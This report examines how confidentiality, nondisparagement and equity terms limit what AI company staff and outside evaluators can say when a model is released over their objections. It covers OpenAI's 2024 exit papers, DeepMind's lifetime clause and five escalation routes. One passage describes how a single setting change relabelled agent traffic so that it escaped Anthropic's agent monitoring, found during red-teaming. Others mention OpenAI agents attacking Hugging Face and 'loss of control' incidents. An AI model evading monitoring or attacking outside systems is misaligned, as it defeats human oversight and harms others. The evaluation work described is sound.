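# Confidentiality and nondisparagement terms on AI company staff and outside evaluators

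## Who checks AI systems, and what their contracts forbid

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own staff test new frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) for dangerous abilities before release, and often invite outsiders to test them too. The agreements these testers sign usually include confidentiality terms, which limit what they may disclose, and sometimes nondisparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. These terms matter most when a tester warns that a system is too dangerous to release and the company releases it anyway.

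Here, a checker is a person or organisation, inside or outside the developer, that assesses whether an AI system is safe to train, use or release. Decision-makers overrule a checker when they hear the concern and go ahead anyway. Escalation means taking the concern past the person who overruled it.

### Four kinds of checker

Current employees usually see the most. A safety researcher at a developer can watch a model change during training, read incident reports and question the engineers, but depends on the developer for a salary. Former employees no longer have that job to lose, but what they know quickly becomes outdated. Some of their promises to the company still bind them after they leave, and they may still have a financial stake in it.

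Most outside evaluators under contract are small specialist organisations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a questionnaire (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs were among the testers of its o3 model, and that testers received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. This is pre-release access, meaning access to a model, or to information about it, before the public has it. Most such testing has run through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator send a model inputs and read its outputs but shows little of the company behind it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for also giving evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for work of roughly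 this kind, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The remaining group is government evaluators, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time. Both are government bodies, but unlike regulators, they test with the developer's consent under these voluntary agreements.

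People in the field often call outside evaluators "third parties", which suggests more independence than many of them have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes between developers who test their own models, contractors, and true third parties, whose strength it attributes to having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. An evaluator who has signed a secrecy agreement does not meet that standard. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) bases its definition of an audit on deep, secure access to non-public information, which developers do not give without a contract. An evaluator who signs one learns more than someone relying on public information, but is less free to speak.

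The developer also chooses who gets the contract. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in to or pays for one, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

### Why developers want secrecy

Some of the reasons for confidentiality are commercial. Training methods are trade secrets, and a rival who learned of an unreleased product could rush out a competing one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried in October 2026 that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories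 at the same time.

Security is another reason, and a good one, because a description of the sandbox that confines an AI agent, or of the agent's permissions, would help anyone trying to get around them. Charnock and colleagues also list less sympathetic motives: developers may fear that an assessment will uncover improprieties and damage their reputation, or that a court will later compel disclosure of documents they have shared.

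Few people who check AI systems object to secrecy itself. METR, a nonprofit that has tested many OpenAI models, calls it "very reasonable" for a developer to review an evaluator's report for sensitive intellectual property. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

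METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 produced an example of such information. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic with a particular label, and Charnock and colleagues recount that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and so hid it from the monitoring. Testing the released model could not have revealed this flaw, and publishing it before a fix would have shown others how to evade the monitoring. A model may also show worrying behaviour halfway through training that leaves no visible trace in the released version.

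In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good the safeguards are and how likely various harms are. They said the companies have weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Legislators have since addressed this to a limited extent. An Illinois statute of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that California's law of September 2026 creates an official status for independent verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in NDTV's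 *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said that staff speaking out is often "the only way" people find out about harms.

### What each term blocks

A confidentiality duty is a contractual duty not to disclose non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. Employees usually take on this duty when they join, and outside evaluators normally do so by signing a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public.

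A nondisparagement term can forbid criticism of a company even when it rests only on public facts, as in this invented example: "The company promised two months of testing, did nine days by its own published account, and was reckless to release the model." A confidentiality term can forbid someone from reporting a secret test result, even if the report criticises nobody. An invented example is: "In an unpublished test the model broke into a defended network in nine of twenty attempts."

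A confidentiality duty forbids the statement about the network but not the charge of recklessness. It would also forbid disclosing a favorable result, such as the model failing all twenty times. A nondisparagement clause forbids the charge of recklessness, even though any reader could verify the facts behind it. Whether it also covers the test result depends on its wording, since a number can damage a company without any expression of blame. A checker who has signed both kinds of term may be unable to make either statement.

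Publication review is a developer's contractual right to read, and often to approve, an evaluator's report before it appears. A right limited to confidential information lets the developer remove a confidential test result but not the evaluator's criticism, while a right to approve the full text lets it remove both. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, can also remove conclusions that depend on that information. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

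Staff can therefore be free to criticise a company while still bound by a strict duty of secrecy. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he could say so. Within weeks OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled "sensitive information", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without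 knowing what the three shared.

Other terms concern money. Vested equity is ownership or profit rights that an employee has already earned by working. A general release is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. A tender offer is an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash, which they have few other chances to do. Each of these can restrict speech if the company makes the money depend on a signature or on silence.

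Exceptions come from the contract or from the law. A carve-out is a contract clause that permits a disclosure the contract would otherwise forbid. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation or contract enforcement, whatever the parties have signed.

### The five routes

An overruled checker can take a concern to five places.

1. Senior management. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer holds formal responsibility for the company's safety policy. This route exposes no secrets to outsiders, but it often leads back to the people who overruled the checker. A single executive may also have reasons to play a finding down, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

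2. The board, or a body with a comparable oversight role, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can overrule managers. Employees may know how to reach them, while an outside evaluator may have no agreed way to do so.

3. An independent expert body, with enough technical knowledge to judge the concern and no stake in the release. The signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter asked companies to set up an anonymous channel to one. The institutions that might fill the role, such as bodies to settle disputes over findings, are still at an early stage, on the account of Kalkar and colleagues.

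4. A regulator or legislator, taken broadly to include public authorities that can investigate, sue or change the law. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

5. The public, directly or through journalists. This route needs nobody's permission to open, and a disclosure made this way also reaches competitors and attackers. Nobody can take it back.

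The three researchers OpenAI dismissed addressed their letter to the board and the company's safety committees and also published it, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### An invented case

Developers commonly publish danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has one for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, unless certain safeguards are in place.

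Ana works on the developer's safety team. In her unpublished test, the new model breaks into a test network in nine of twenty attempts. Ben works for an outside evaluator that has pre-release access under an NDA. His team tests the model through an API, and it succeeds in eight of twenty attempts. Ana and Ben each conclude that the model exceeds the threshold and that the safeguards are not ready. Ana tells the head of safety and then the chief executive. Ben's organisation says the same in the draft report it sends to the developer. The executives read both, answer that the test network was weaker than a real one, and release the model.

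The executives may be right about the network. We can also suppose they broke no law, because the company set the threshold itself. The *Right to Warn* letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

A contract term can limit what Ana and Ben do next by forbidding speech, penalizing it, or keeping the checker from learning enough to have anything to say.

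Ana's confidentiality duty forbids her from giving a journalist the nine-in-twenty figure. If she hasn't signed a nondisparagement clause, she may still call the release reckless, but she has to leave out her best reason for thinking so, so readers must choose between her word and the company's. Ben's report is subject to publication review, so the developer may be able to remove the same kind of figure before anyone else sees it.

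People who are free to speak may still be deterred by what they could lose. Ana could lose her job, and if she resigned, her vested equity could be at stake, as it was for departing OpenAI employees under the exit agreement described in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. Ben's organisation could lose access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, acknowledged a related pressure after investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their findings.

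Limits on access apply before evaluators have anything to report. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The November 2026 agreements give evaluators more to look at, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the agreements exclude the company's internal messaging and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. Under such terms, Ben might never learn that Ana had run nearly the same test and reached the same conclusion. The executives would know both results, but Ana and Ben would each think that no one else had reached that conclusion.

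## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and vested equity

Until May 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI risked losing much of what they had earned there. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the company's "superalignment" safety team, had just resigned. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned", though he criticised the company's safety culture a few days later. On 22 May, Vox published a second report, along with the documents.

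### Equity with a condition attached

Vox reports that OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity in a company then valued at about $80 billion. The equity consisted of units that gave holders a share of any future profits. The units were tied to a holding company called Aestas, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for them. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Startup employees tend to think of vested equity as their property, much like salary they have already received.

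The Aestas agreement required unit holders to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. If a holder didn't sign, their units were cancelled as of the day they left, and they had to return any payments from those units since then.

An employee who read this clause on joining would probably have expected to give up the right to sue, because it referred only to claims against the company and its other members and did not mention criticism or secrecy. But it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI write the document. The clause protected a few of the departing employee's rights from the release, such as claims about events after the departure, but it did not protect the right to speak.

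### The exit papers

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent them a letter and a contract. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The contract, headed "General Release", offered signers only the right to keep their vested units, with no severance pay.

In the nondisparagement clause, paragraph 14 of 25, the departing employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause also protected the company's officers, directors and investors. Disparagement, unlike defamation, doesn't require a false statement, so a true statement could violate the clause. The clause had no end date, which fits Piper's description of a lifetime ban.

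The wording about harming the company's reputation left some room for argument. Under such a contract, Ana, the hypothetical safety researcher whose employer released a model over her objection, could have argued that she wanted to prevent an accident, not hurt the company. But she would have had to persuade a private arbitrator, and if she lost, she would normally have owed the company's legal fees.

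Another paragraph required the departing employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper reports that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. But in the version Vox published, the duty applied to the "terms", so a former employee could perhaps have admitted to signing something, but not to having promised to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee had nothing bad to say about OpenAI or had agreed not to say it.

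If OpenAI established that a departing employee who signed had breached the agreement, it could recover the employee's equity units and its own legal fees. Employees who signed therefore risked losing their equity each time they gave an interview or published a blog post, whereas those who refused to sign faced that risk only once, within about two months.

The release also repeated and widened the confidentiality duty that employees had accepted on joining. It defined proprietary information to include policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", and departing employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. OpenAI specified that the earlier confidentiality agreement would remain in force whatever happened to the release. This became important when the company abandoned the nondisparagement clause.

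The agreements still let departing employees file charges with state and federal agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations. Departing employees could also obey a court order, after promptly notifying OpenAI's human resources department, and exercise rights under US labour law that no contract can remove. But they gave up any money from an agency's proceedings, and this waiver became the subject of a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They also gave up their existing legal claims, including whistleblowing claims, as far as the law allowed.

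### Seven days to decide

The holding company's agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if they didn't sign within seven. Vox reviewed two cases in which the release expired after a week. One employee asked for another week to study it, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature "within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

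Departing employees had only a week to find an employment lawyer, explain an unusual equity structure and get advice on a 25-paragraph contract. The contract still required them to affirm that they were signing voluntarily, without duress, and that they either had a lawyer or had chosen not to use one. The deadline came from the exit papers, since the Aestas agreement did not impose one.

Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. He then received a second set, which replaced the threat that he would lose his units with a warning that, without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other chances to sell that the company might arrange.

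This threat was nearly as serious as the first, because a holder could not transfer units without the company's consent. OpenAI had given the holding company's manager, another OpenAI entity, the power to decide who could take part in each tender offer, how many units they could sell and at what price. The company could therefore prevent a critic from selling any units, even if it let them keep them all.

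The agreement also let the company buy out a former employee at any time for the fair market value of their units, which would end their share in any later growth. The company could remove a holder for "Cause", or if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel the units at its sole discretion. This power was narrower than Vox's description of it as a power to wipe out the equity of any employee whom the company terminates, because it required one of those grounds. However, an executive might well have judged a prominent critic's continued membership to be materially adverse.

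### Who signed, and what Altman knew

In OpenAI's first response to the initial report, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

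Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had a provision about "potential equity cancellation", repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it contained |
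|---|---|---|
| Holding company agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancellation of units without a release; company control of tender offers |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel | The requirement to sign within 60 days to keep vested units |
| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Nondisparagement, secrecy and recovery of equity after a breach |

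The holding company's agreement contained a clause that cancelled the units of anyone who failed to sign a release. Altman signed the agreement for both sides, once for the manager and twice for the members, for whom the manager acted under a power of attorney.

Altman may have signed the agreement without reading all of it. It runs to more than 50 pages and amended an earlier contract. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, so the clause may have been old text that nobody looked at again. He also wrote that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the long delay "is on me". This gives some support to Altman's account. The promise of silence also appeared only in the exit papers, not in the agreement Altman signed.

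That last point is only a limited defense of Altman, because his apology concerned the cancellation of equity, which the agreement provided for. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the document without his knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer the question. In a 2025 court filing in the litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in company practices, according to Fortune (2025). The documents show that Altman approved the power to cancel equity, but not whether he knew about it.

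Kwon is in a weaker position. The requirement was in plain words in a short letter that he had signed himself.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Piper reports that he publicly confirmed he had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum.

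Kokotajlo discussed the equity he had given up in a thread on the forum LessWrong, which simeon_c had started by asking whether funders should reward him. Kokotajlo was unsure how to value the equity and gave no dollar amount, but estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. When another participant asked what he meant, he explained that for every 85 dollars he gave up, the family had 15 left.

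He explained, "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", adding that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. Although he had avoided the new promises at great expense, he pointed out that he was still not completely free to speak, because of the confidentiality duty he had accepted when he joined.

Participants in the thread that simeon_c started disagreed about what others should do. Some wanted to repay part of his loss so that later leavers would be more willing to refuse. One suggested funding a lawsuit instead, since a ruling that OpenAI couldn't take vested equity would help every former employee, including those donors never heard about. Another, who had signed several ordinary NDAs with OpenAI, defended these as standard practice but thought that a secret nondisparagement agreement should disqualify a person from any role in which others might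 take their silence about a company as approval. This would apply, for example, to a former employee who advised a government on AI companies but couldn't reveal the agreement.

Kokotajlo expected to lose his vested units when he decided not to sign, but it is less clear whether he did. When Altman apologised, he invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him if they were worried. A participant in the thread noticed that this invitation did not cover Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing. OpenAI later promised former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. If the company kept this promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, though he had made his decision before the promise was made.

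### What an unused threat costs

Altman said in OpenAI's defence that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat could still have influenced departing staff. In an invented example, Ana resigns with 2 million dollars in vested units from an employer that uses OpenAI's old exit papers. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will cancel the units if she doesn't sign, so refusing carries an expected loss of 600,000 dollars.

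0.30 × 2,000,000 dollars = 600,000 dollars

She would lose an expected 600,000 dollars by refusing to sign, and no money if she signed and kept quiet. Refusing would leave her free to criticise the company, but most of the benefit of any warning she gave would go to other people.

For most people, the average loss understates how bad the risk is. Suppose Ana's equity, like Kokotajlo's, is 85 per cent of her family's wealth, which leaves about 353,000 dollars in other savings. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the 30 per cent risk of losing the equity is as bad for Ana as a certain loss of about 1.02 million dollars, because her family would have only the other savings to live on if she lost it.

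Suppose 20 employees in Ana's position do the same calculation and sign. The company gets 20 promises of silence. Because everyone signed, it never had to carry out its threat to cancel their equity, so it can truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's equity.

OpenAI's actual record was probably not quite like this, since the company later said it had not taken equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That suggests some people refused and kept their units. If Ana had known that earlier leavers had refused without losing anything, she might have reduced her estimate to 5 per cent, which would have lowered the expected cost of refusing to 100,000 dollars. But OpenAI's representatives were telling people that refusal could affect their equity.

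The defence matters for the people who refused to sign, because anyone who kept their units and could still sell them lost much less than they had feared. But it doesn't help those who signed because they believed what the company had told them in writing.

### Whether the promise was enforceable

OpenAI might have had trouble enforcing departing employees' promise of silence. To be binding, a contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. In the General Release, OpenAI offered only the vested units, which the employee had already earned. If those units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI was giving nothing new in return for the promise.

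The holding company's agreement required anyone who left to sign a general release of claims, so OpenAI could have replied that the units had always come with a condition. But a lifelong ban on criticism is different from a release of claims. The dispute over this point would have depended on whether the words "form and substance acceptable to the Company" allowed OpenAI to add any terms it liked.

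The argument about missing consideration would be much weaker where the company had offered something new in return, such as extra money or a promise not to disparage the employee.

None of this helped departing employees much in the spring of 2024. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California lawyer and one of four experts in employment and labour law whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Few leavers could get an opinion like that within seven days, and those who did would still have had to risk their savings to act on it. The contract also required disputes to go to private arbitration, which does not usually produce a public ruling that others can rely on. If an arbitrator had struck out one term, the rest of the contract would have remained in force.

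Even if a former employee had won outright in court, OpenAI could still have decided whether they took part in tender offers. It could exclude someone without suing them or proving that they had broken a promise.

The secrecy clause made this worse by preventing leavers who had signed from comparing their terms. Confidentiality agreements are common in the technology industry. A 2018 survey by the workplace network TeamBlind, cited by IT Brew (2024), found that over 15 per cent of respondents felt that an NDA had silenced them. An OpenAI employee could easily have taken the exit papers for normal practice, as the company's representatives implied they were. Leaked documents and a journalist's reporting later showed that they were not.

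### The release of May 2024

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company said it would not try to cancel anyone's equity for speaking out. It also promised to remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told current staff about the change.

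Most former employees who had signed were now free to criticise OpenAI, except those whose nondisparagement clause was "mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them. The clause in the published General Release bound only the employee, so people who had signed that version were free. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

OpenAI did not say publicly who the others were. An ordinary reason to treat mutual promises differently is that a company that releases the other party may still have to keep its own promise. But OpenAI could have offered to end both promises. An employee normally needs some bargaining power to get a mutual clause, so the exception may have applied mostly to senior people, whose criticism would have been the best informed. The exception also left in place the clauses OpenAI would have had the best chance of enforcing,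 because it had given something in return for them.

The promise about equity also had gaps, because excluding someone from a tender offer or buying them out at fair market value does not cancel their equity. When Vox asked about tender offers, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that "we don’t expect that to change", but did not commit to keeping it that way. Vox argued that OpenAI should promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

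OpenAI has since changed its structure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a plan to turn its for-profit limited liability company into a public benefit corporation, so the 2023 agreement doesn't show what staff sign today. Equity is still difficult to sell. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity, which he described as a huge proportion of his net worth, was still locked up and that he was "stressing about what’s going to happen to it". He didn't accuse OpenAI of using the equity to silence him, but someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

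Most importantly, former staff were still bound by confidentiality, because that duty came from a separate agreement they had signed on joining. In its statement to Vox, OpenAI also did not mention the secrecy of the exit terms, or the legal claims and money from government agencies that former staff had given up.

### The five routes before and after

The table shows what a former employee who had signed the standard version was allowed to do under the wording of the published papers. It leaves out practical obstacles, such as the trouble a former employee may have getting a meeting with the board.

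| Route | Under the exit agreement | After 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Open, since the ban on criticism covered only statements to third parties | Open |
| The board | Open for the same reason | Open |
| An independent expert body | Dangerous to criticise the company; no non-public information without consent | Free to criticise; still no non-public information without consent |
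| A regulator or legislator | State and federal agencies open, but without any financial reward; no express exception for voluntary disclosures to legislators or foreign regulators | Free to criticise to any of them; the confidentiality duty still limits what legislators and foreign regulators can hear |
| The public | Closed to harmful criticism and to non-public information, with equity at stake | Open to criticism; closed to non-public information |

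The reversal made the most difference to what Ana could say publicly. She could then have called the release of the model reckless without risking her equity, but she still couldn't have published her test result.

Events in June 2024 showed the effect of this limit. Kokotajlo, by then helping to organise the open letter on a right to warn, publicly accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because other agreements still prevented the employees from saying more. They may instead have had little more to reveal, and their confidentiality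 duties made it hard for readers to know which was true.

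## Nondisparagement clauses at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI put its ban on criticism into papers that employees signed as they left. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had a similar ban in the contracts of some of its British staff, but is not known to have threatened their equity. This ban became public in October 2026, when two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work said they had promised never to criticise the company.

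### Two resignations in October 2026

Research engineer Sofia Liguori spent three years at DeepMind, where she used machine learning to route power through electricity grids. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day the BBC carried an interview in which she said, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes this remark and gives the fullest account of what followed.

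Liguori had first tried to change the company from within. She joined a union drive and helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026, according to HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. After Google announced a contract for classified work with the Pentagon in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She eventually decided petitions were not enough.

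Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left earlier in October. He objected that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little way of knowing what they were, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. The contract restricted domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Kirsch doubted these safeguards were sufficient.

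Kirsch had also complained about his own contract, saying that he raised its nondisparagement clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, on X. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures. According to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), he also wrote that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism.

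Liguori's complaint was about Google's customers, and she had no secret test result to reveal. A clause that forbids "any criticism" would cover her complaint as well as a safety researcher's. If Ana, the hypothetical safety researcher, had signed such a clause, it would have barred her from calling her employer's release reckless, even after she left.

### The protest and Google's answer

Liguori's interview led other DeepMind staff in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company.

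On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". The spokesperson did not say whether Google would amend existing contracts.

Google's answer therefore treated staff differently depending on when they joined and whether they had left. New hires' contracts forbid them to criticise the company while they work there, but not after they leave. Staff who joined earlier may still have contracts that forbid criticism for life, though Google has promised not to enforce this once they leave. Neither measure lets current employees criticise Google in public. A safety researcher who wanted to warn the public before a release, when it could still affect the decision, would usually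 have to resign first.

### Signed on joining, for life

*Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian news report on the dispute, notes that many staff had signed the clause as a condition of being hired. People starting a job have little idea what they may later want to say about their employer. Most would think it excessive to turn down the job over a clause about hypothetical criticism, so the company can get the promise while offering little in return.

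DeepMind staff who signed the clause on joining also have no chance to refuse it when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo could decline OpenAI's exit papers because the company needed a new signature from him when he left, whereas a DeepMind researcher who resigns in protest may have made the promise years before. Outsiders therefore learn less about people who leave DeepMind. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a 2024 forum post, praised Kokotajlo for not signing and noted that another person had declared himself free of any nondisparagement obligation to OpenAI. Readers could give more weight to what these two said, or did not say, about the company. DeepMind staff who signed on joining cannot declare themselves free of such an obligation.

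A nondisparagement promise signed on joining may also be easier to defend in court than the one in OpenAI's standard release, because the employer gives the job in return.

The contract that the Post reviewed banned criticism even after employment ended, with no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). A lifelong ban on criticism is harder to justify than a long confidentiality duty, because trade secrets lose their value as technology advances, while criticism of a company's public conduct may stay relevant for decades.

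Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* says that Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-authored a post announcing new principles without those prohibitions, and he later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Anyone can compare the two versions and call his remark misleading, but a former researcher under a clause like the one Kirsch describes would break a contract by doing so, even decades later.

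Kirsch's other complaint, the missing exemption, matters even though UK law voids such a clause to the extent that it bars protected disclosures. An employee who reads only the contract sees a complete ban and may never find out about the law. If the contract included an exemption, they would learn about their rights when they read it.

| | OpenAI's standard exit papers, 2024 | DeepMind clause in some UK contracts |
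|---|---|---|
| When employees signed | On leaving, with seven days to decide | On joining, in many cases |
| Duration | No end date | No end date |
| Cost of refusing to sign | Possible loss of vested equity | Possible loss of the job offer |
| Cost of breaking the promise | Possible loss of vested equity, plus the company's legal fees | Possible lawsuit; no known equity penalty |
| Reports to authorities | Express exception for state and federal agencies | No exemption for protected disclosures, according to Kirsch |
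| Company's response to criticism | Released most former staff from the clause | Promised not to enforce it against leavers; changed the terms for new hires |

How much the DeepMind clause forbids depends on its exact wording, but IBTimes UK gives only Kirsch's summary. If the summary is accurate, a critic at DeepMind could not argue that they meant the company no harm, as a critic at OpenAI might have.

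### Waiving a clause and removing it

Current employees told the Post that Google should delete the clause from existing contracts. Google says it will not enforce the clause, and one of the employees doubted that it could. Deleting the clause would prevent the company from changing its mind and trying to enforce it.

A company can withdraw a promise made in an internal message. The clause lasts for life, so a researcher who leaves at 30 might depend on that promise for another 50 years, under executives who never made it. Google, DeepMind's parent company, abandoned its public 2018 prohibitions on weapons and surveillance in less than seven years.

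The promise has some legal value. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on it and it would be unfair to let the company break it. A former employee who criticised Google in November 2026 could use this defence. But a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and leavers would then have to be careful again about what they said. Leavers would also need proof of what the executive had promised, and a message on an internal platform is hard to retrieve once they have lost access.

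Even if a court would refuse to enforce the clause, a critic may have to pay to establish that. A simplified formula shows why:

expected cost of speaking = chance of a lawsuit × (legal costs the speaker can't recover + chance of losing × damages)

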